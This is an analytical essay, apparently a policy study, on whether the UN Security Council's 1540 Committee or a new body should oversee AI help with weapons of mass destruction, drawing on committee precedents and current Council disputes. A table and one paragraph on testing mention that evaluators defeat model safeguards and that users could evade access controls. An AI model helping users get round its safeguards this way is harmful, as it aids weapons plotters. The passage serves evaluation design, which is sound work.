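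So the Council can revise the no-objection procedure. In theory it could give an AI committee a rule like the one for the Al-Qaida list, so that an updated technical threshold took effect unless all the members agreed to stop it. I doubt this would be easy. The Al-Qaida precedent is weaker than it looks because members made that concession after courts in Europe had ruled for people on the list, and no comparable pressure exists for AI.

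### The working group that stopped reporting

The Council adopted Resolution 1566 on 8 October 2004, five weeks after the mass hostage-taking at a school in Beslan, Russia. It already had a sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Taliban, but no equivalent for other terrorists. It set up a working group of all its members. According to the UN Security Council's *Working Group established pursuant to resolution 1566 (2004)*, the group was to examine practical measures against terrorists who were not on the list, and the possibility of an international fund for victims.

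Within a year, in Resolution 1617 of July 2005, the UN Security Council also urged the group to look at how Al-Qaida and the Taliban were using the internet for propaganda and incitement.

Very little seems to have come of this. The UN Security Council lists three reports from the group, dated December 2005, December 2007 and December 2010. Shortly before the last report, Turkey's ambassador, Ertuğrul Apakan, told the Council that the group had held its first meeting that year "after a four-year interval".

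The group still exists. Security Council Report's *Security Council Subsidiary Bodies* (2023), a chart of the Council's committees and groups, lists the United Arab Emirates as the group's chair. The chart labels three other bodies inactive, one of them since 1973, but not this one. *Five months after target date, Council finally names 2025 bureaux of its subsidiary bodies* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists France and Russia as the group's vice-chairs for 2025. The group may have met since 2010 without publishing anything, but a body with no listed report for this long is not doing much about the problem it was meant to address.

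Members lost interest, probably because any wider list would have forced them to agree on who counts as a terrorist, which the UN has never settled. The group also had no new duties to follow up and no regular national reports to read, so it had little to do unless members sought out work.

Modest status alone doesn't explain the failure. The Council's Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict has the same status, and Heller, who chaired it in 2009 and 2010, reported that it had adopted conclusions on 11 countries and made its first field visit, to Nepal. That group works from the Secretary-General's reports on particular conflicts, which give it new cases to consider. A Council body that only studies AI would be less likely to fail if it, too, had a regular report to examine.

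### New duties for an old committee

Resolution 2178 is the clearest case of the Council creating binding duties without also creating a committee. The Council adopted it on 24 September 2014, at a meeting chaired by President Obama, when thousands of people were travelling to Syria and Iraq to fight for ISIL (Islamic State) and similar groups. Resolution 1373 already required states to punish terrorism, but many national laws did not clearly cover someone who had only boarded a plane to join such a group.

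The Council required every state to make it a serious crime to travel abroad, or try to, for terrorism or terrorist training, or to pay for or organise such travel. It asked the Counter-Terrorism Committee, "within its existing mandate", to identify the main gaps in states' ability to stop foreign terrorist fighters, to collect good practices and to help arrange technical assistance.

The new duties suited the committee, which already examined national terrorism laws and whose expert staff already visited states to assess them. The staff could add questions about the new duties to those reviews. By the end of 2015 the committee had produced non-binding principles on foreign fighters, working much faster than it later did on newer technologies.

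In 2014 the Council only called on states to require airlines to hand over passenger information before arrival. Resolution 2396, adopted unanimously in December 2017, made this an obligation and also required states to develop the ability to collect and analyse airline booking records. The Council again relied on the Counter-Terrorism Committee. This shows that the Council can oblige governments to make private companies supply data that helps detect a plot, and that it can use an existing committee to do so. A duty on states to make AI companies report suspected weapons plots would be a similar kind of rule.

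A reporting rule for AI companies would be harder to write than the rule on airline passenger data in Resolution 2178. Airlines already collected most of the information for their own purposes, and a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, set standards for sending it. An AI company would first have to decide which of its users' questions suggest a plot. The Council also never defined terrorism, and human rights lawyers warned that governments could use the new offences in Resolution 2178 against opponents. An AI resolution could easily repeat this weakness if it left "dangerous AI capability" undefined, which would give governments similar latitude.

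A busy committee may neglect a subject the Council assigns to it. In Resolution 1624 of 2005, the Council called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism and directed the Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor their efforts to do so. Five years later Apakan, then the committee's chair, told the Council that the committee should "dwell more" on the issues in that resolution, incitement in particular. The 1540 Committee could likewise give AI little attention because it is already busy with export controls and states that have never updated their reports.

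### Wider sanctions

Extending the Al-Qaida sanctions regime to ISIL was legally much simpler. ISIL had grown out of Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, which had been on the sanctions list since 2004, so its members were already eligible for sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2015), the committee made 31 new listings between September 2014 and June 2015, before the Council changed the committee's name. On 17 December 2015, at a meeting of finance ministers, the Council adopted Resolution 2253, which added ISIL to the names of the list and the committee and made support for ISIL an explicit ground for listing.

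The wider mandate did not keep the committee productive. In 2024 a delegate complained that it had not sanctioned anyone since the previous year, "in large part due to political obstacles", as UN Press reported. The committee still had the legal authority to make new listings, but it needed consensus to do so.

The Council had done something similar in December 2009, when it gave its Somalia sanctions committee responsibility for new sanctions on Eritrea. Heller, who chaired this committee too, said that it had to revise its guidelines and that its investigators got a wider mandate. The Council lifted the Eritrea sanctions in 2018 but kept those on Somalia, so it can add a subject to a committee and later remove it without closing the committee. This is some evidence that AI, if added to the 1540 Committee's work, could later be removed.

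### The 2016 addition to Resolution 1540

The Council has already supplemented Resolution 1540 without changing the obligations it set in 2004. The Council adopted Resolution 2325 on 15 December 2016, after the 1540 Committee's comprehensive review that year. Resolution 2325 asked states to take account of scientific advances. The Stimson Center notes that it also stressed work with industry and outreach to the parliaments that have to pass the necessary laws.

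The Committee revised its matrix the year after the 2016 resolution, which is modest evidence that a supplementary text can change what the Committee asks. The resolution did not protect the Committee from its members' disputes. Britain later complained that a permanent member was blocking the Committee's outreach, according to UN Press. The resolution is a good precedent for a modest AI text that directs the Committee's attention. It is little evidence of whether members would accept new duties for AI developers, because no one had to accept new duties in 2016.

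### Which cases resemble AI?

The sanctions cases are the least useful comparison. Once a committee adds a person to a sanctions list, every state must freeze that person's assets and stop their travel. Resolution 1540 has no such list and leaves each state to write, fund and enforce its own laws. Adding ISIL to a list took a few paragraphs, but adding AI to the 1540 system would require some 190 governments to work out whether they had anything to regulate and, if so, which models to regulate and how. The sanctions precedents would matter more if the Council decided to punish individuals who misuse AI, as Lithuania has suggested.

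Resolution 2178 is a closer precedent, because it too asked for national laws against a threat that existing law only partly covered. It is most relevant to the parts of the AI problem that concern what a plotter does. If the Council required states to criminalise serious preparation for a chemical attack, including preparation with a chatbot, the 1540 Committee could check the relevant laws much as it does now.

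Imposing duties to test AI models or protect their weights looks more like the situation in 2004. The Council then had a counter-terrorism committee with a related mandate but without the right specialists, and it created another committee. The comparison is not conclusive, because the Council could instead hire AI specialists for the 1540 Committee. Part of the case for a new committee in 2004 was also that weapons trafficking went beyond terrorism, whereas AI assistance with these weapons falls within the 1540 Committee's subject.

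The Council has sometimes imposed new duties without creating a new committee, as Resolutions 2178 and 2396 directly show. New committees have also not always been active, but I would give this finding less weight because it rests mainly on the Resolution 1566 group, which could only make recommendations. A committee that monitored binding AI duties would at least have national reports to read.

A more recent body, the working group on general sanctions issues, also started slowly. The Council created it in 2024, but it got its first chairs only at the end of May 2025 because of a dispute over who would chair the Council's subsidiary bodies. Sievers and Daws report that the dispute put most of the work of these bodies, both new and existing, on hold for five months. A new AI committee would need a chair from the same negotiation, but assigning AI to the 1540 Committee would not have avoided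 the delay.

The evidence from these six cases is also limited. The Council did not assign threats to committees at random. It presumably gave foreign fighters to the Counter-Terrorism Committee because the fit was good, so the result may reflect that fit more than the general merits of extension. Reports and listings measure activity, and it is much harder to tell whether any of these bodies prevented an attack.

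The most serious limit of these precedents may be that the Council adopted them unanimously. Sievers and Daws describe a marked increase in divisive votes since 2000, and especially since 2010. The members that agreed on foreign fighters in 2014 all saw ISIL as an enemy. On AI, the governments with the most development to regulate also have vetoes, and they regard the leading developers as national assets.

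## Could the 1540 Committee handle AI, and would a new committee do better?

The 1540 Committee could probably keep a record of states' AI laws if it added one or two specialists to its staff. At present it could not judge whether those laws work, and any one of its 15 members can stop it from trying. A new committee would have a clear mandate and could hire AI specialists from the start. But the same 15 governments would sit on it, and their disagreements, some of which have little to do with Resolution 1540, have caused most of the present Committee's problems.

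### The Committee's condition in 2026

Every January the Committee is supposed to send the Council a programme of work, which sets out its meetings, outreach and other tasks for the year, but often it has had none to send. One stalemate lasted two years and had ended by March 2023. In August 2025 Denmark and Slovenia complained that the Committee had again failed to adopt a programme, according to the United Nations press summary. The chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, reported seven formal meetings in 2024 and only two in 2025 by then. The members agreed on a programme in February 2026, but it expires on 31 January 2027.

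The Committee is also short of staff. In March 2026 the Group of Experts had six of its nine members, and Greece told the Council that filling the empty posts was long overdue. United Nations meeting summaries show that the Committee was already discussing the vacancies around the end of 2024. It is unclear whether the Committee has filled any since March.

The Committee began 2026 without a chair because of disputes unrelated to its work. Council members negotiate the chairs of all their subsidiary bodies as a package, so a dispute over one body holds up the rest. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States seems to have first opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti sanctions committee, which Colombia gave up. Members then disagreed over the Iran sanctions committee. The United States, Britain and France say that "snapback", a mechanism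 in the 2015 nuclear agreement, has restored the UN's old sanctions on Iran and the committee that oversees them. China and Russia say the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, so they refuse to include that committee in the package.

An analyst at the International Crisis Group said that Russia, with implicit support from China, was retaliating for the decision to reimpose sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). Russia's ambassador blamed Western members, saying they refused to reconsider outdated sanctions. On 19 August the ten elected members and the five due to join in January said that the Council's subsidiary bodies still had no chairs. They called this the longest delay in the Council's history (Latvian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members*, 2026).

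The Council does not seem to have announced a settlement since then, and relations among its members are no better. Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026) reports that on 5 December Secretary-General António Guterres called the Council "paralysed". He was talking about its failure to choose his successor, but he blamed the same divisions among the major powers.

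In the meantime the Council's president, who changes every month, stands in for the missing chairs. Britain submitted the 1540 Committee's programme in February, and the United States presented the committee's annual report in March. The presidents do only the urgent work, partly because some members apparently think normal business would reduce the pressure for a deal. They can also decline a task. In May China preferred not to circulate a report of the Iran committee, so Colombia had to do it in June. A president who thought AI was outside the 1540 Committee's mandate could delay the subject in the same way. A proposal that needs months of negotiation would also have a different person in charge every month.

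The Committee is more capable than all this suggests. In 2025 it had a chair for only about seven months, yet it adopted its first technical guide and a plan for the 2027 review. According to the United Nations text of the chair's statement that November, the Committee and its experts had also visited four states at their invitation. These were all established tasks, however, so they are much weaker evidence of whether the Committee's members could agree to take on a new one.

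### What the members disagree about

Russia says it helped initiate Resolution 1540, and it does not oppose the Committee as such. It objects that other members want the Committee to do things the Council never asked of it. In August 2025 its delegate argued that the resolution places serious obligations on national authorities and must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs. The delegate therefore rejected any function of "control and oversight", along with "digital development and information security" and several other topics.

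In March 2026 Russia repeated the objection, saying that the fight against terrorism, sanctions issues and the development of new technologies all go beyond Resolution 1540, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts. The reference to new technologies is broader than the previous year's wording and comes closer to AI. Russia also said that the Group of Experts answers only to the Committee and cannot act on its own. The text of Resolution 1977 supports this point well, since it placed the experts under the Committee's direction.

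The United States and Britain complain that Russia uses the no-objection procedure to keep the experts from attending events. In August 2025 the American delegate accused Russia of hindering their attendance, particularly at events with Western sponsors or on sensitive topics such as the development of synthetic pathogens. The delegate said Russia had also recently objected to an expert joining a forum on how states carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain told the Council in March 2026 that unwarranted objections were continuing. Both countries reason that experts barred from a meeting cannot advise the officials there. According to Security Council Report, the United States would therefore like the Committee to supervise the experts less.

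These accounts of private events come from one side. But if the American account is right, Russia has already objected to subjects that are hard to place outside the mandate. Resolution 1540 requires national laws against biological weapons, and those laws are plainly meant to cover synthetic pathogens. AI assistance also matters a great deal in this area, so an expert who wanted to attend a workshop on AI and biology could expect the same objection.

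Still, the objections are selective. The United States itself counted 25 events on five continents that the Committee supported in 2025.

The United States has a separate dispute with China over export controls and whether China blocked the 2025 programme. The US delegate also accused China of spreading disinformation to developing countries, and China's delegate took the floor a second time to reject the charge. China says controls should not deprive developing countries of technology for peaceful uses, so it would probably object more to what the Committee wrote about export controls than to AI as a topic.

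### Would AI be mandate creep?

Mandate creep, the growth of a body's work beyond what its founding text authorises, can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose the Committee adds a question to its matrix about whether national law requires AI companies to monitor their users. A small justice ministry with no AI policy assumes from the question that the resolution requires such a law. The experts then run a workshop on how to write one. At the next review, somebody counts the states without such a law and reports the number as a gap. After five years, governments are under pressure to meet a standard that the Council never voted on.

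This is a reasonable worry, and AI makes it worse than most technologies would. A model that can explain a laboratory method can also write political propaganda and computer code, so a discussion of how to supervise it could easily turn to speech or cybersecurity.

Resolution 2663 gives the other members a good answer, though. Russia voted for it, and it asks the Committee to take note of how non-State actors use new technologies. The mandate may well exclude "the development of new technologies" as a general subject, but it covers their use by someone trying to make a nerve agent. The Committee could therefore ask about AI only where nuclear, chemical or biological weapons are involved. For example, it could ask whether a state's law punishes a person who uses a chatbot to help a chemical weapons plot, but not about AI-generated disinformation. A question about monitoring users would be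 a borderline case, because the 2004 text does not clearly require monitoring.

The no-objection procedure also limits the danger, because Russia can stop the Committee from expanding its own work. Only the experts could drift into new work without a Committee decision, through what they say at workshops and write in draft guidance. That may be why Russia insists so firmly on supervising them.

A sceptic can reply that consent is hard to take back, because a member that wants to remove a question from the matrix needs everyone else's agreement. This makes it rational for members to object early, even to a harmless question. The Committee might ease this concern by adopting an AI annex that lapses after the 2027 review unless the members renew it.

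Russia's objection, then, is weak against a discussion of AI assistance but considerably stronger against questions that imply a new duty. Unfortunately, a member can block a proposal without having the better argument.

### What would the experts need to know?

The experts took part in workshops in 2025 on export controls, biosecurity, nuclear security and the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the American statement in March. This work suggests what they are good at, and none of it requires experience in testing AI models or protecting them from theft.

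How much that matters depends on what the Committee wants from them. Reading an AI law is mostly legal work, but judging whether the law would stop anyone takes technical knowledge.

| Measure a state might report | What a specialist in arms-control law could check | What would need an AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for model weights | Whether the law covers downloads and has penalties | Whether its threshold catches the models that matter |
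| Testing before release | Whether tests are compulsory and which authority sees the results | Whether the tests would reveal useful help with a weapon |
| Protection of weights | Whether developers have a legal duty to prevent theft | Whether the defences would stop a skilled intruder or a dishonest employee |
| Access controls on hosted models | Whether companies must identify users and report suspected plots | Whether a user could get round the controls with new accounts or innocent-looking questions |

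Testing is probably the hardest of these to judge from outside. A developer can report that its model refused every dangerous request, but this shows only that the safeguards worked against those requests. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, an evaluator has to remove or defeat them and then compare the model's help with what people can find elsewhere. Only this second kind of test is much use for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. An expert who did not know the difference might record a law requiring the first kind of test as equivalent to one requiring the second.

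The gap is smaller than it looks for the matrix, because the Committee records whether a law exists and its experts do not inspect laboratory security either. After some training, they could fill in the second column of the table for most states. For physical security, however, they can refer to detailed guidance from bodies such as the IAEA. AI has no equally settled standards, so to write a guide on AI, they would have to judge which practices are good.

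Filling the three vacancies could bring in some of this knowledge without creating new posts, but the appointment process is an obstacle. When Guterres (2018) appointed a coordinator for the group, the Committee had nominated the candidate, and the rules required the Committee's prior consent. Russia wants the vacancies filled but says that new technologies are out of scope, so it might well refuse a candidate whose main qualification was in AI. A biologist who also understood biological design tools would be harder to refuse and perhaps more useful.

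Giving one of the committee's nine expert posts to an AI specialist would leave one fewer for nuclear, chemical or export-control work. That loss would matter because the nine experts already cover 193 states and three kinds of weapon.

### Where could the Committee borrow expertise?

**National AI institutes** have the most relevant skills. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in a few other countries test advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. But a detailed account of which questions a model answers well would help someone planning an attack, and governments are unlikely to share one with a committee that includes their rivals. The institutes could more easily teach the Committee's experts how testing works than hand over results. Most of the experienced institutes are in Western countries, and if Russia does object to events with Western sponsors,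 it would presumably object to training by these institutes too.

**The UN's scientific panel on AI** is more acceptable because the General Assembly created it and its members come from all regions. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters and told it not to prescribe policy, so it could inform the Committee about the general risk but not judge whether a particular country's threshold makes sense.

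UNIDIR's AI centre is probably the easiest source. Its staff already explain technology to disarmament diplomats, and they could train the experts or draft a background paper before the 2027 review. But the centre is a research body and has no power to inspect a developer's models.

AI companies know their own systems best. They can describe how they look for suspicious users, what this costs and how often the alarms are false. But they also have an interest in telling the Committee that their existing safeguards are enough. Hearing from American and Chinese developers together would let members compare their accounts, and might be easier to agree on than a briefing from one country's industry.

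A standing list of outside specialists might suit the Committee better than any single institution. The UN already keeps such a list for the Secretary-General's Mechanism, through which it investigates alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. States had nominated 660 qualified experts by December 2025, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026). They stay in their ordinary jobs until the UN needs them. The UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI) was also expanding a pool of individual experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in June, according to its *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2026).

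An AI list on this model would cost little and could include people from many countries. But the existing mechanism belongs to the Secretary-General, who does not need the 1540 Committee's permission to call on anyone. If the Committee kept its own list, members could object each time it wanted to call on someone. The Council could avoid this by letting the experts consult anyone on the list without further approval, although Russia would probably see that as giving the experts the autonomy it opposes.

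Borrowing would be enough for the matrix and perhaps for a guide, but not if the Council asked the Committee to keep a technical threshold up to date. Someone would then have to follow new models all year and take responsibility for the advice.

### Would AI displace unfinished work?

The Committee still has much to do on the duties set in 2004. Eight states have never submitted a first report, and the Committee wrote to them again in September 2025. By November, only 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, had submitted voluntary action plans.

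Requests for help also take a long time to answer. In August 2025 Alfaro reported 33 requests from 24 states. The Committee has since written to 11 states that had asked for help before January 2022, to ask what they still needed. Some of them may therefore have waited more than three and a half years for a complete answer.

These states often want quite basic help. In March, Liberia asked for help with better detection equipment at its main airport and the port of Monrovia, and with disposing of old radioactive sources from hospitals. If experts also had to work on model weights, they would have less time to find someone to pay for such requests.

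The extra work of recording AI laws should still be manageable. The six experts are now updating the matrices for all 193 states, or about 32 each, compared with about 21 each for a full group. If checking a state's AI laws took half a working day, checking all 193 would take about 97 working days, or 16 per expert. The real figure might be lower because many states have little AI law to check.

Workshops, translations and replies to governments that wanted help with an AI law would take much longer. The Committee could reduce this work by starting with countries that have significant AI developers or biotechnology industries, but that might be awkward because the states singled out would include several permanent members. Colombia also reminded the Council in March that equitable treatment is one of the principles guiding its work.

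The older work can also help prevent AI-assisted attacks, which is a better reason to protect it than fairness to the states that are waiting. An attacker with a very good chatbot still has to obtain a pathogen or a precursor chemical, and a locked freezer or an alert customs officer can stop them. These controls work no matter which model the attacker used or whether its weights were public. Moving staff from biological controls, the area with the fewest national measures in 2010, to AI laws could therefore make AI-assisted attacks easier, at least in countries that have neither biological controls nor AI laws.

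If the Council paid for extra posts to handle AI, the conflict would mostly disappear. But it would be unwise to plan on new posts, because the Council has left three of the existing nine empty for a long time and the UN is cutting staff.

### What would a new committee change?

A new committee's main advantage would be a founding text that named AI. No member could then argue that the subject was out of scope, as Russia can with the 1540 Committee. The new committee would not have to split its meeting time between AI and export controls, and the Council could define the expert posts around model testing, security and biological design. Specialists might also be more willing to join a body focused mainly on AI than to take a single AI post among nine.

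A new committee would settle only some of the current disputes. The United States and Russia would still disagree about how closely to supervise the experts, and they would have to settle that question again in the founding resolution. China's objections to export controls would apply to model weights at least as much as to laboratory equipment. The argument over Iran has left every Council committee without a chair.

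A new committee would add one more chair to those that Council members must agree on each year. Members are supposed to reach a provisional agreement by 1 October for the following year, but they have never met that target. Security Council Report's suggested remedies include letting members who stay on the Council keep their posts, having a vice-chair take over automatically when the chair leaves, and assigning posts by rotation or by lot. The Council could write one of these rules into an AI committee's founding text, which would give the new body a better start than the 1540 Committee had. But it could also adopt the same rule for all its committees, and the elected members are already working on that.

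A permanent member can also end an expert panel by vetoing its extension. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel that assists the Iran committee, although 11 members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia had ended the panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024. Sanctions panels are more likely to be vetoed than an AI panel would be, because they report on named governments' violations. An AI panel would still be at risk if its mandate needed frequent renewal and it published something unwelcome about a permanent member's developers. The 1540 Committee's mandate lasts until November 2032, which gives its experts more security than a new panel with a two-year trial period would have.

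The new committee would have to recruit from scratch. It would need people who understand both AI and weapons, many of whom could earn far more at a company, and it would have to balance their nationalities. Pakistan told the Council in March that the 1540 experts should be chosen for merit and expertise, with geographical rotation. This is a fair demand, but much of the experience of testing the most advanced models is in a handful of countries, so merit and rotation would conflict for the first few appointments.

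For small states, a new committee would probably mean mainly more reporting. In some of them, the official who handles Resolution 1540 also handles the chemical and biological treaties, and perhaps counter-terrorism reporting. If such a state put biological design tools on its control list, it would have to tell the 1540 Committee, because the 2004 resolution covers listed technology, and then describe the same law to the AI committee in different terms. Governments that have not updated their 1540 reports in years are unlikely to keep up with reporting to two committees.

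The Council could reduce this burden by having both committees accept one report with an AI annex, and by allowing states without AI developers to answer only the questions about criminal law. It could also let the two groups of experts share a database and send joint requests for missing information. But each committee would have to approve the common form, so a member that disliked one question could delay the form in either committee.

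## Would adding AI endanger the agreement behind Resolution 1540?

Adding AI probably would not undo any of the duties the Council imposed in 2004, because they would stay in force even if the negotiations went badly. The political agreement behind those duties is easier to damage. Many governments accepted Resolution 1540 only after its sponsors assured them that it would stay narrow, and when some members tried to add to it in 2016 and 2022, they got much less than they wanted.

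### The bargain of 2004

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in September 2003. American officials spent nearly three months on a first proposal, three more persuading the other permanent members and a final month winning over the rest of the Council, according to the Arms Control Association. They wanted a vote in April because Pakistan, which had many objections, would take over the Council's presidency in May.

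China was the last permanent member to agree. Early drafts called on states to prevent suspicious shipments and "if necessary interdict" them, which suggested boarding ships at sea. Datan found that a draft of 24 March 2004 replaced this with "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", and that China accepted the text only after the word "interdict" was removed. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), China's delegate said that China had asked for the deletion.

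More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at that meeting, an open debate on 22 April. The United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004) reported widespread support for the aim but also doubts about the content.

Many of the doubts were about the Council making law for every state. Pakistan asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation, and disliked giving this task to a body in which five nuclear powers have vetoes. India had no seat on the Council, but its ambassador, Nambiar (2004), complained in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was increasingly assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers". India would not accept "externally prescribed norms or standards, whatever their source" if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty.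 Brazil and Algeria supported the aim but wanted Chapter VII to apply only to the resolution's first three paragraphs, which the Council did not accept.

The other common complaint was that the text said almost nothing about disarmament. Peru argued that non-proliferation and disarmament had belonged together since 1965, and South Africa saw "only a passing reference" to disarmament. Britain replied that "bringing in too many additional issues would, to be frank, risk deadlock". But the sponsors added a preamble line encouraging states to carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined. Datan suspects that the American and British drafters had left disarmament out of the early versions so they would have something to concede.

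Pakistan also won several changes, as its delegate explained at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The sponsors grouped the binding paragraphs together, which made it harder to read the others as binding. They added "henceforth" to the preamble to show that the duties did not apply to past events, and made clear that no state had to join a treaty. Pakistan then voted in favour, while repeating that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Not every change weakened the text, since the Committee's proposed lifetime grew from six months to two years.

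The vote was unanimous, but several members had consented to the resolution as an exceptional, limited measure. Germany's delegate said the Council was setting goals and states would write the concrete rules. Pakistan and Algeria hoped that a treaty on non-State actors would follow, which would have ended the Council's role as a substitute legislator. No treaty covering all three kinds of weapon has followed, so the agreement still depends on the sponsors' assurances. The Philippines had said before the vote that it accepted those assurances as "articles of faith".

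### What happened to later additions

According to Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016), the 1540 Committee needed more than two months of intense negotiation to agree on its 2016 review report. Britain, the United States and Spain, which chaired the Committee, wanted substantial changes, while Russia and China saw no need for radical ones. Russia seems to have worked hardest to weaken the report. Members argued over how to describe new threats and whether listing gaps would shame some countries or burden small ones that posed no risk.

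That year, the United States wanted the Committee to consider recommending new obligations for states, an idea that resembles what binding AI duties would require. By the time the Council adopted Resolution 2325, this had apparently been reduced to a request that the Committee discuss how best to enforce paragraph 2. The supporters of change still got their new language on science and outreach.

The 2022 renewal was more difficult. In February the Council extended the Committee's mandate by nine months, to 30 November, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). Two days before the mandate was due to expire, Mexico put its fourth draft of the renewal under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless a member objects in time. Russia objected to an annex on the Group of Experts' roles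 and to a paragraph on women's participation.

Mexico replaced the annex with an instruction to the Committee to review its internal guidelines. According to Security Council Report, Russia then circulated a rival draft that simply renewed the mandate, and withdrew it only after Mexico moved the paragraph on women to the preamble. The American delegate, Robert Wood, said he was "disappointed that one council member blocked efforts" to improve the Committee's work. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee* identifies that member as Russia. The review report, which the Committee finished the day before the vote, had caused similar arguments, including one over how to refer to new and emerging technologies.

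The Council did not remove any duty from the 2004 text in either year. The only losses in the bargaining were improvements that some members had proposed. This is fairly reassuring, but two negotiations are a small sample, and neither involved rules for an industry that the United States and China consider strategic.

### The argument for leaving it closed

Someone who opposes reopening the subject could argue as follows:

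1. Covering AI assistance requires a new Council text.
2. A new text invites other members to make demands in return.
3. Those demands could weaken duties that already exist.
4. The Council should therefore leave the subject closed.

The first premise is only partly true. Resolution 1540 already requires states to punish people who knowingly use AI to help a weapons plot, and governments can add AI to their own laws. A new Council text is necessary only to bind every state to further duties, such as making developers test their models. The argument therefore does not count against steps that need no new text, although Committee guidance also requires the consent of 15 governments, and any of them can ask for something in exchange.

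The record since 2004 supports the second premise. But states can make their demands without a new text, as China and Pakistan already do at the Committee's briefings to the Council. A negotiation would mainly give them more leverage.

The third premise is the weakest as a matter of law. A supplementary resolution does not amend the 2004 text. If the Council negotiated over AI for six months and failed, every state would still have to prohibit the same conduct and control the same materials, and the Committee's mandate would still run to November 2032. If a member insisted on exempting software from export controls, the text would need nine votes and any permanent member could veto it. The veto makes binding AI duties hard to adopt, but it also protects the existing duties. An opponent therefore cannot impose a weaker rule on everyone else, though tired sponsors could accept one in exchange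 for an AI paragraph.

The conclusion that the Council should not reopen Resolution 1540 is therefore too strong. The Council cannot really avoid reopening the subject, since it has to negotiate over the 1540 Committee again by 2032. The argument also leaves out the drawback of doing nothing, which is that the gaps in the duties imposed in 2004 would remain.

A better argument for caution concerns the understanding that states write their own rules. A duty to test AI models before release would be much more specific than anything in paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540, and India or Pakistan could fairly say that the Council was breaking its word. If the Council again asked only for "appropriate effective" controls, it would honor the 2004 agreement but leave states the wide discretion that phrase allows.

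### What could still go wrong

Weak wording on AI could affect how governments read the existing duties in Resolution 1540. The International Court of Justice lets interpreters consult other resolutions on the same issue. If the Council only "encouraged" states to consider controls on AI models "where appropriate", a government that had never controlled downloads of listed technology could cite that wording as evidence that the Council considers all controls on software optional. The argument would be poor, because the 2004 definition would still include "technology", but today the government has no such wording to cite.

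A second danger is that Russia might accept an AI paragraph if the same resolution restricted what the Group of Experts can do without approval. Mexico's supporters wanted the 2022 annex partly to give the experts more freedom, but an annex with different wording could give them less, and Russia could veto any later attempt to change it. The restrictions would affect all of the experts' work, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

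Members that oppose an AI text could also retaliate in the Committee. A permanent member that strongly opposes the text can veto it, so it has little reason to retaliate. Retaliation seems more likely from a permanent member that abstains to avoid the embarrassment of a veto, or from an elected member that loses the vote. Either could then block a guide, an expert's trip or the next programme of work.

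UNODA's *1540er* (2026) reports that many Council members consider filling the vacant expert posts essential to the Committee's effectiveness, so appointments would be another target. The disagreement over Iran shows that members carry disputes from one body into another.

### Access to technology in return for controls

China's likely demands have hardly changed in 22 years. On the day the Council adopted Resolution 1540, China's delegate said that all countries must keep their right "to utilize and share dual-use science and technology" for peaceful purposes. In August 2025, according to the United Nations summary, China called for an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use and for a "non-discriminatory" export-control order.

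Pakistan objected in 2004 that the lists of closed groups such as the Australia Group could not bind states outside them. In 2025 it repeated a proposal for an open-ended UN working group that would promote equitable access to technology and look into cases where suppliers had refused access. Pakistan's term on the Council ends this month, so another member would have to take up the idea, and China is the obvious candidate.

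These demands have some merit, and more for AI than for nerve-agent precursors. A model that can propose a toxin may also help a university hospital look for a drug, and most countries cannot train such models themselves. The harm the demands would do depends on where they appear in the text.

A line in the preamble would have little effect. The preamble to Resolution 1540 already says that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, and that peaceful aims should not serve as "a cover for proliferation". The Council could safely repeat both statements for AI. In Resolution 1887 (2009), reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Council underlined the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then called for stricter export controls on sensitive nuclear goods in the next paragraph. A resolution can therefore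 include language on both access and controls without one cancelling out the other.

Pakistan's working group would not by itself weaken any duty, but it might put pressure on licensing officials, because a supplier state would have to defend its refusals to other governments. Some refusals are based on intelligence the state cannot share.

An operative paragraph directing states to lift restrictions on peaceful use would be much worse. A government might refuse to license a listed biological design tool for a foreign laboratory because it cannot establish who would use the tool. Paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 requires controls on end users. But the laboratory's government could reply that the laboratory's work is peaceful and that the new resolution entitles it to the tool. The licensing official would then have two conflicting Council texts, and might approve the export to avoid a diplomatic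 dispute.

Poorer states would probably ask for money and training too. According to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the 2022 review attributed some states' difficulties with Resolution 1540 to a lack of funds, technical expertise and legal frameworks. Helping states write AI laws would cost donors money but strengthen the system. States could also revive the old complaint about disarmament by asking why the Council regulates a hobbyist's model but not the permanent members' military AI.

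### The implied gap

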